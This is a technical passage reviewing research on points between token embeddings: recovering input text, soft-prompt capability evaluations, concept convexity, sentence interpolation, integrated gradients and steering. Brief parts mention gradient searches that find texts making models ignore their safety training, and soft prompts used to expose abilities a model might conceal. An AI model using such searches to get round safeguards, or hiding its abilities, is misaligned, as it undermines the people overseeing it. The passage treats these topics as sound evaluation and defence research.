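SODA, Skapars and colleagues' own method, uses a softmax temperature of 0.05, at which a score difference of 0.2 gives one token 55 times the weight of another. After each step, it rounds the blends and checks whether the resulting text has a loss of zero. It shrinks all the scores by 10% at every step, so that the influence of old gradients fades, and periodically starts again from random scores.

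These additions matter more than confining the search to blends, which make up the convex hull of the embeddings. Without the shrinking, the resets and a change to the optimiser, searching over blends recovered 23.4% of the texts, about the same as searching over free vectors.

Longer texts are much harder to recover. SODA recovered every text of up to three tokens but only 13.6% of ten-token texts. It did better on natural text, recovering 95.7% of excerpts from stories like those in the model's training data.

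#### One token at a time

The problem is easier if the searcher has the hidden state at every position, because each one depends only on the tokens up to that point. The searcher can find the first token, hold it fixed, and move on to the second. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, did this for ten-token texts in GPT-2 small. For each position, they optimised a free vector to reproduce the hidden state, then tested the tokens nearest to that vector.

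With up to 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of the texts. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84%, and also increasing the candidates to 10,000 brought it to 97.5%. But 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the last improvement comes largely from trying more tokens rather than from better vectors.

Słowikowski and Majewski report that the most common failures were "the", "and", "of" and the comma, and suggest that these tokens lie in a crowded part of the embedding table. They are also among the most common tokens in English, so they would probably account for the most failures even if every token were equally hard to recover. A wrong token also disrupts the search at later positions, so some tokens fail for reasons unrelated to their embeddings.

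*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) introduced a more effective method, SipIt. It rounds to a token after every step, tests that token, and rules it out if it doesn't reproduce the hidden state. SipIt recovered all 100 texts that Słowikowski and Majewski used for comparison, and was 27 to 47 times as fast as their method.

PEZ also rounds at every step, but it recovered none of the texts in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, so rounding alone can't explain SipIt's success. The more important differences are probably that SipIt works on one position at a time, detects when a token is right, and never retries a wrong one.

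No method is best for every problem. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) compared methods for recovering the prompt behind an image. PEZ's prompts had an average similarity of 0.346 to the originals. GCG did worse than PEZ and about as well as random search, which fits the evidence that estimates of the effects of token swaps are unreliable. An image-captioning model beat all three, with a similarity of 0.397.

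### What a vector-level failure means for text

Security researchers can search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and vectors are easier to search than tokens. But even if a vector causes a failure, there may be no text that causes the same failure, because the vector may lie in a region that no token sequence reaches, like the low-loss midpoint in the example.

When a model's weights are open, a failure caused by an inserted vector is a practical weakness, because anyone can insert the vector. Users of a chat service can only write text, so its developers need separate evidence about whether text can cause the same failure.

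A vector-level test is more informative about text when it finds no failure. The search could have reached every text of the tested length, so a thorough search that finds nothing suggests that no text of that length causes the failure. This isn't proof, because gradient searches can miss solutions. In its main test, SODA failed to find a fifth of the texts, even though all of them existed.

The discretisation gap is no protection in itself. Researchers have used gradient-guided searches to find texts that make models ignore their safety training.

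#### Counting the vectors

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes soft prompts as a way to measure how close a model is to having some capability. The evaluator trains soft prompts of different lengths and finds the shortest one that achieves a chosen level of performance:

distance = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

where L(n) is the loss with n trained vectors and T is the threshold. If there is no natural threshold, the evaluator can instead look for the point where another vector barely helps, so that L(n) − L(n + 1) is below some small number. (Nordby's printed formula subtracts the losses in the opposite order, so any improvement at all would satisfy it.)

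This gave very different distances for different tasks in Pythia-70M, a small language model. For repeating a single token indefinitely, one vector lowered the loss from 19.1 to 1.81, and four lowered it to 0.0004. For predicting chess moves, the loss fell from 2.99 to 0.99 as the prompt grew to about 512 vectors, before levelling off. Even the best prompted model struggled to produce legal moves.

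A long soft prompt can also supply information that the model lacks. Pythia-70M's embeddings have 512 entries, so a prompt of 512 vectors contains 262,144 trained numbers, enough to encode a good deal about how chess moves are written. Nordby suggests that the prompt repurposed existing parts of the model rather than bringing out an ability to play chess. A short distance is therefore better evidence of an existing capability than a long one.

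Nordby also argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide how it works from a soft prompt, because the same kind of gradients shaped the model. This would make soft prompts valuable for testing models that might conceal their abilities. But the argument holds only if the search succeeds, and Nordby's results show that it sometimes doesn't. On a pathfinding task, soft prompts of 64 vectors did worse than those of 16 in two of the three models, probably because training stopped too early. A failed search could therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the soft prompt wasn't trained well enough.

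The method needs access to the model's weights, so it mainly suits developers and the outside evaluators they work with. The largest model Nordby tested had 1.1 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the measure works for much larger ones.

### Training on the space between words

Blends can also help defenders. Suppose a sentence has ten words, and each could be any of eight synonyms without changing the meaning. That gives over a billion versions, too many to test separately. But they all lie in the region formed by blending the synonyms at each position. A point in this region has 80 weights, and gradient descent can search the region for the point where a classifier does worst.

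If the classifier gives the right answer throughout the region, it does so for every version of the sentence. The reverse isn't true, because a model can be safe against every synonym and still fail on a blend of them. In the earlier example, suppose an attack succeeds when the loss is below 0.5. It then fails at both tokens, with losses of 1.0 and 1.2, but succeeds at their midpoint. Training the model to resist that blend may reduce its accuracy without making it any safer against text.

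Two training methods use such regions. Dirichlet neighbourhood ensembles replace each word's embedding with a random blend of the word and its synonyms. Adversarial sparse convex combinations search for the most harmful blend instead, with a penalty that favours blends dominated by one word. As in prompt search, the penalty is meant to keep the result close to something a person could write.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden states rather than its input embeddings. It can prepare the model for failures that the developers have no example texts for, but some of the perturbed states may be impossible to produce with any text.

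Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training on disturbed vectors with training on real text. Their classifier read news articles one character at a time and sorted them by topic. The attacker tried to cause mistakes by swapping characters.

| Training | Successful attacks | Errors on unaltered articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.16% | 8.27% |
| With harmful noise added to the character embeddings | 87.43% | 8.03% |
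| With harmful character swaps | 69.32% | 7.65% |

Training on vectors helped, but training on real swaps helped much more and gave the fewest errors on unaltered articles. Swaps had an advantage in this comparison, because the attacker used the same kind of change. The comparison also doesn't show how well training on blends would work, because a blend always moves an embedding towards characters that an attacker could really type, whereas noise can push it in any direction.

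## Where interpolation works, and methods that rely on straight lines

Most of the experiments so far looked at points between two different words. Claim C, that the vectors a model treats as one concept do not form a convex set, is about points between two examples of the same concept, such as two posts on the same topic. Interpolation has worked better between such examples, which counts against the claim. It has also worked better in embedding spaces trained with a decoder that turns vectors back into text.

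### Why concepts might be convex

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent things as points in a space with dimensions such as colour and size, where similar things lie close together. In his theory, natural concepts occupy convex regions of this space, so if two shades are both red, every shade between them should be red as well. The proposal covers only natural concepts, roughly those that children learn without much instruction and that many languages have a word for, which would include "red" but not "red or green".

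Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues summarise his reasons in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023). A learner who assumes that concepts are convex can generalise from a few examples to everything between them. Convexity also helps people agree on what a word means, and it lets them combine concepts, because the overlap of two convex regions, such as "red" and "small", is convex too.

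Convex regions also arise if people classify things by comparing them with a typical example, or prototype. A point x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when

2x·(q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|²

This inequality is linear in x, so the points that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The points closest to p satisfy one such inequality for every other prototype, and together these inequalities define a convex region.

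Designers can build such regions into a network. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, trained an image model on coloured shapes and represented each concept, such as "red" or "small", by a bell curve along one dimension. The points where a bell curve exceeds any given height form an unbroken interval, so these concepts are convex by design. Language models are not designed this way, and nobody arranged their hidden states to match human judgements of similarity, so researchers have to measure whether their concepts are convex.

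### Measuring convexity in trained networks

Tětková and colleagues measured it in networks for five kinds of data: images, speech, movement recorded by wrist sensors, newsgroup posts and pictures of blood cells. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer of each pretrained network, and also fine-tuned the whole network for the same task. They treated all the examples a network put in the same class as one concept.

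Their Euclidean score tests straight lines:

1. Take two examples that the network puts in the same class, and record their hidden states at some layer.
2. Choose ten evenly spaced points on the segment between the two hidden states.
3. Run each point through the remaining layers.
4. Calculate the share of the ten points that the network still puts in that class.

Their graph score allows for curved regions. They link each example to the ten examples with the nearest hidden states, find the shortest route along these links between two examples of the same class, and calculate the share of examples on the way that also belong to the class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no route scores 0. A crescent-shaped class could score well, because a route from one tip to the other can follow the curve.

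The text network was RoBERTa, which sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Random topic labels give a graph score of about 5.1%. RoBERTa's graph scores before fine-tuning were well above this and roughly constant across the layers, while its Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the network. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy from 60% to about 69% and made the topics more convex. For the blood cells, where random labels give about 12%, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after.

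In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of fine-tuning in six vision models. They used 27 broad object categories, for which random labels would give a graph score of about 4%. They also showed the models sets of three images and checked how often each model picked the same odd one out as people had.

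| Model | Graph score before fine-tuning | Graph score after | Change in agreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 72.5% | +6.6 |
| ViT large | 58.7% | 68.3% | +10.0 |
| BEiT base | 20.5% | 64.8% | +1.3 |
| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% | −0.7 |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% | −7.4 |
| data2vec large | 57.7% | 71.8% | −6.4 |

The graph score rose by 26.9 points on average, but average agreement with people hardly changed, and agreement fell in half of the models. So a network's concepts can become more convex without becoming more like people's concepts.

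*Nature Communications* published the study by Tětková and colleagues in 2025. According to *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university (Jensen, 2025), the published version also found that convexity is common, that fine-tuning increases it, and that it predicts how well a network will learn a class. The prediction is weak, at least in the 2023 version. There, a class's convexity before fine-tuning correlated with its accuracy afterwards at 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, which would account for only about 5% or 6% of the differences in accuracy. These correlations also pool all five kinds of data, although the convexity scores depend on the number of classes and are not directly comparable between kinds of data.

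A high Euclidean score doesn't rule out gaps either. Suppose two examples of a class lie in separate regions, each extending 40% of the way to the other example, with a different class in between. Eight of the ten points would still get the right label, for a score of 80%. The pretrained movement network scored about 80% in its first layer, but we can't tell from the average whether its regions had gaps or just slightly irregular edges. Reporting the scores of the middle points separately would help distinguish the two.

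The graph score uses only real examples, so it provides no evidence about the points between them. Both scores for RoBERTa describe whole posts, not single tokens. The study is therefore good evidence that the hidden states for a topic are grouped together, but weaker evidence that every blend of two of them would still belong to the topic.

### Convex by construction

The Euclidean score reaches 100% in the last layer of every network, which follows from the mathematics of the classifier. Let a(k, x) be the score of class k for the hidden state x. If class k beats class j at both x and y, then at any blend of the two

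a(k, λx + (1 − λ)y) = λa(k, x) + (1 − λ)a(k, y) > λa(j, x) + (1 − λ)a(j, y) = a(j, λx + (1 − λ)y)

The equalities hold because the last layer is linear and the softmax doesn't change which class ranks first. RoBERTa's Euclidean score therefore rises towards the end of the network partly because the later layers are close to one where a score of 100% is guaranteed.

The same proof applies to a language model's top prediction, with tokens in place of classes. It also holds just before the final normalisation in models that use RMSNorm and an output table without added constants, because rescaling a hidden state multiplies all its logits by the same positive number.

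Along a straight segment between two final hidden states, after normalisation, a token's probability never falls below the lower of its values at the two ends. If it is at least 30% at both ends, it is at least 30% everywhere in between. The logarithm of the probability is the token's logit minus log Σ exp(z(j)). Because log Σ exp(z(j)) is a convex function of the logits, the log probability at any point on the segment is at least the weighted average of its values at the ends. Averaging logits can also raise the probability of a shared answer, as it raised "yes" from 60% to 83% in an earlier example.

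Neither result extends to concepts that cover several tokens. In the earlier example, the top answer is red at one hidden state, yellow at the other, and green halfway between them. The states whose top answer is red form a convex set, and so do those whose top answer is yellow. But the states whose top answer is either red or yellow do not, because the midpoint gives green. So even in the last layer, claim C can be true for a broad concept and false for each of its parts.

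### Convex regions with sharp borders

A model could give every concept a convex region and still never treat a midpoint as a mixture. Claim C would then be false, and claim B would be true for every pair of words. An extreme case is rounding each vector to the nearest token by distance. The tokens then act as prototypes, so each token's region is convex, but the result changes abruptly at the border between regions and no vector counts as a mixture.

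The last layer of a language model can behave almost like this. When two tokens compete along a segment, the change from one to the other gets steeper as the model becomes more confident at the endpoints, as shown in the earlier readout calculation. If the model is equally confident at both endpoints, however confident that is, the border stays at the halfway point and the two regions stay the same. Convex regions can therefore have an arbitrarily sharp border between them.

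A straight line can enter and leave a convex region only once, so each concept it crosses occupies a single unbroken stretch of the line. A line from one word to another could still pass through a third concept, as the line from "purple" to "radio" in GPT-J passes through the concept of a group member, but it couldn't return to the first word's region afterwards.

This also explains why the results for "apples" and "bananas" in Llama 3 fit both views. Both words name fruits, and the model classed every blend of them as a fruit, as convexity predicts. They are also different words, and on questions where their answers differ, the model switched from one answer to the other within a limited part of the segment.

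### Sentences between sentences

Sentence embeddings represent a whole sentence as one vector. Some systems, such as SONAR, also include a decoder that turns that vector back into text. SONAR's vectors have 1,024 entries, and a sentence and its translation should get nearly the same vector. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) interpolated between pairs of SONAR embeddings and decoded the results. The table gives one pair in full and summarises another.

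| Share of the second sentence | Running or walking | A restaurant review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | I like to run in the park. | Terrible food, slow service |
| 25% | I like to run in the park. | Terrible food, slow service |
| 50% | I like to walk in the park. | Excellent food, slow service |
| 75% | I like to walk in the library. | Excellent food, quick service |
| 100% | I like to walk in the library. | Excellent food, prompt service |

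Both midpoints are sensible sentences that combine parts of their endpoints, which almost never happened with GPT-J's definitions. But each part still switches, with "run" becoming "walk" before the halfway point and "park" becoming "library" after it, so the midpoint takes one word from each sentence. Halfway between sentences about terrible and excellent food, the decoder produced one about excellent food, not mediocre food. This kind of recombination depends on having several parts that can switch at different points, which a single token usually lacks.

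The decoder's training helps in two ways. First, the decoder has to reconstruct a wide variety of sentences from their vectors, so it is trained on vectors from many parts of the space, whereas a language model's first layer receives only the rows of the embedding table. Second, the decoder learns to write grammatical text, so it will probably produce something fluent even from a vector that corresponds to no sentence.

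That fluency makes the examples harder to interpret. If the embedding were the sum of a vector for the activity and one for the place, the point halfway between the original sentences, "run in the park" and "walk in the library", would also be halfway between "walk in the park" and "run in the library". The four sentences would form a parallelogram, like king, queen, man and woman. The decoder might then produce "walk in the park" because people write it more often than "run in the library", even though the vector is equally close to both.

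Other tests by Kersting and colleagues gave more mixed results. In one, they started at the midpoint between the embeddings of two long sentences about planning a journey, then moved in a random direction by half the distance between them. The resulting vector decoded to a garbled sentence about "obstacle arrangements" that were "consequently timeless". This vector was not on the segment between the two embeddings, because a random step in 1,024 dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the segment.

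They also added slight random noise to the embeddings of two sentences about the costs of a regulation. The decoder kept the general meaning in all ten attempts, but each time it got a range of costs wrong, turning "$7.7 to $87 million" into, for example, $7,700 to $8,700. It might make some of these mistakes even without noise.

Kersting and colleagues say they checked "a number of sentence pairs" but give no success rate. A systematic test would decode the midpoints of many sentence pairs that differ in two places and count how often the result correctly combines the endpoints. Encoding each decoded sentence again and measuring its distance from the midpoint would show whether a suitable sentence lies there or the decoder wrote something plausible regardless.

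Their main application provides no better evidence for interpolation. To check whether a text agrees with a collection of documents, their method averages the steps from one sentence to the next at nearby points in the collection. On reworded pairs of sentences from US regulations, averaging scored 0.978 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, while using only the nearest step scored 0.980.

#### An earlier attempt with GPT-2

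Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, interpolated between sentence vectors without training a new decoder. For each sentence, they used gradient descent to find a vector of 768 numbers. Adding this vector at the input, at every layer and before the output made GPT-2 write the sentence. The method recovered sentences of up to 100 words almost perfectly.

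They then decoded ten steps between pairs of these vectors. Near each end, the output stayed the same or nearly so. In the middle, it was mostly grammatical but often unrelated to one or both sentences. Between "Mine is a long and a sad tale!" and a sentence about an old civil war cemetery, GPT-2 produced "It's a long-running civil war." Between a sentence about a riddle and one about the Taiwan stock exchange, it produced text about a woman with a raspy voice, then a string of web-address fragments. Another pair produced the letter B repeated 24 times.

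Subramani and Suresh describe the space as smooth, but in their examples the output seems to stay much the same near each endpoint and change unpredictably in between. They used greedy decoding, which may make the changes look more abrupt than they are. SONAR's midpoints are better, which suggests that training an encoder and decoder together helps, but SONAR is also newer, and both studies show only a few pairs.

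#### Blends as training material

A rough blend can be useful even if its meaning is unclear. Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, used blends to create new mathematics problems for training small models. They took two problems from a part of the training data with few examples, averaged their token embeddings position by position, and told the small model to copy the result. A larger model then wrote a new problem from the two originals and this copy.

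Granite 3 8B Code Instruct scored 79.0% on a test of school mathematics after training on 4,500 such problems, compared with 77.3% after training on problems based on randomly chosen examples. With 1,000 problems, Mistral 7B scored 72.5% instead of 55.8%. These gains may have little to do with the blends, because the method also chose its examples differently and gave the larger model two of them instead of one. The blended text could have had no effect on the larger model's output. Testing the method without the blending step would show how much blending contributes.

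### Integrated gradients

Some interpretability methods rely on the points between embeddings without decoding them. Integrated gradients is a widely used method for estimating how much each word contributed to a model's output, such as the probability that a film review is positive. It starts from a baseline input x′, usually a row of padding tokens, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. For entry i of the input embeddings, the contribution is

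IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

where F is the model's output and α is the share of the way to the real input. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at a few dozen evenly spaced points. A word's contribution is the sum over all the entries of its embedding.

The contributions of all the words add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output. This property, called completeness, holds for any smooth path between the two inputs, even one through meaningless vectors, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the difference between its end values. Completeness is often given as a reason to trust the method, but it doesn't show that the points along the path are meaningful.

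The path affects only how the total is divided among the words. Suppose the output is F = a × b, where a and b stand for two words and both rise from 0 to 1. If they rise together, each gets half of the credit. If a rises first, b gets all the credit, because F stays at zero until b begins to rise. The choice of path matters because integrated gradients moves all the words at once. If only one word moved while the others stayed fixed, its contribution would be the effect of replacing it with padding, whatever the path.

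Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that points on the straight line can be far from any word's embedding. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may be a poor guide to how it processes real text.

Sharp borders would make this problem worse. In the earlier plateau example, where the loss falls along an S-shaped curve, about three-quarters of the change happens in the middle fifth of the segment. The gradients there would determine most of the explanation, even though those points are the furthest from both the padding and the real words.

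#### A path that stays closer to words

Sanyal and Ren's alternative, discretised integrated gradients, replaces the straight line with a path that passes closer to real words. At each step, the method picks one of the current word's nearest neighbours. It adjusts that neighbour's embedding so that every entry lies between its values in the original word and the baseline, then repeats the process from the chosen neighbour. To calculate each entry's contribution, it multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point and adds the results.

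To compare the methods, they replaced the top 20% of words by contribution with padding and measured the average change in the log probability of the model's original prediction. A more negative number means the method picked out words that mattered more. The table compares integrated gradients (IG) with one of two versions of the discretised method (DIG), the one that always chooses the neighbour needing the smallest adjustment.

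| Film reviews | DistilBERT, IG | DistilBERT, DIG | RoBERTa, IG | RoBERTa, DIG | BERT, IG | BERT, DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | −0.950 | −1.222 | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.670 | −0.879 |
| IMDB | −0.446 | −0.878 | −0.733 | −0.683 | −0.641 | −1.152 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | −0.424 | −0.501 | −0.368 | −0.393 | −0.789 | −1.056 |

The discretised method did better in eight of the nine comparisons, though only slightly in two. People who ranked explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets also preferred it to integrated gradients. Their preference shows that the explanations looked convincing, but not that they accurately reflected the model's calculations.

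It is less clear that the method works because its points are closer to words. The bent paths were still some distance from real words. For DistilBERT on SST2, for example, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. The correlation between this distance and explanation quality averaged 0.32 across the nine settings. Individual correlations ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, and each probably rests on just three methods, the only ones for which the study measured the distance.

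A more informative comparison is to choose each word on the path at random from the whole vocabulary, instead of from the current word's neighbours. The score for DistilBERT on IMDB was still −0.834, which is about 90% of the way from integrated gradients to the best discretised version. On Rotten Tomatoes, the figure was about 65%. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on passing through related words, and may come from breaking up the straight line.

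Because the method's steps are uneven, the contributions don't add up exactly to the change in output. Sanyal and Ren reduced this error by bringing back some interpolation, inserting the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points on the path. Repeating this three times cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9% and hardly increased the distance from real words, but the score on SST2 worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

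### Steering along a line or a curve

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs:

h′ = h + c·v

Here v is a direction associated with some property, such as answering in German, and c sets the strength. A common way to find v is to average the hidden states for texts with the property and subtract the average for texts without it. The average for texts with the property lies inside the region their hidden states form if that region is convex, but may lie outside it if the region is curved.

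The days of the week show how averaging could go wrong. Because they form a cycle, a model might arrange them in a circle. If they are evenly spaced, the average of all seven is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every day and represents no day in particular.

Interpolation would work over short distances on such a circle. The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday points exactly towards Tuesday and lies 0.38R from it, compared with 0.78R from Monday and Wednesday. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only 0.22R from the centre, so its distances to the different days are much more alike.

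Steering with one fixed vector would be less reliable. Adding the difference between Tuesday and Monday to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Thursday should give Friday, but the result is still closest in direction to Thursday and has shifted slightly towards Wednesday. It also lies 1.76R from the centre. Rotating the hidden state by a seventh of a turn would advance every day correctly. For a real model, a fair comparison would apply each method to all seven days and count how often the model then names the following day.

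A straight line approximates a curve well when the step is short compared with the curve's radius. A step of length s along the tangent to a circle of radius R ends about s²/(2R) away from the circle, which is 2% of the radius when s = 0.2R. When s = R, the exact distance is 41% of the radius.

Long steering steps can also weaken everything else the hidden state encodes, even if the property itself corresponds to a straight direction. If v is perpendicular to the hidden state and equally long, normalisation shrinks the original content to 71% of its previous strength. If v is three times as long, only 32% remains. This may be one reason Qwen often gave empty answers in Akar's experiment with German, when the optimised vectors had to reproduce a shift of double strength.

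The linear approximation is most reliable at the end of the network. Adding c·v to the normalised final hidden state changes the difference between the logits of tokens i and j by exactly c·v·(W(i) − W(j)), where W(i) and W(j) are their rows in the output table. In earlier layers, stable regions can cause a small c to have little effect and a slightly larger c to have a large one, so doubling c need not double the effect. Adding v in these layers can still be useful if the developer only needs to reach some state with the desired property and tests the output at several values of c. Using c to control the amount of the property precisely requires evidence that the model's response is close to linear over the whole range of values used.
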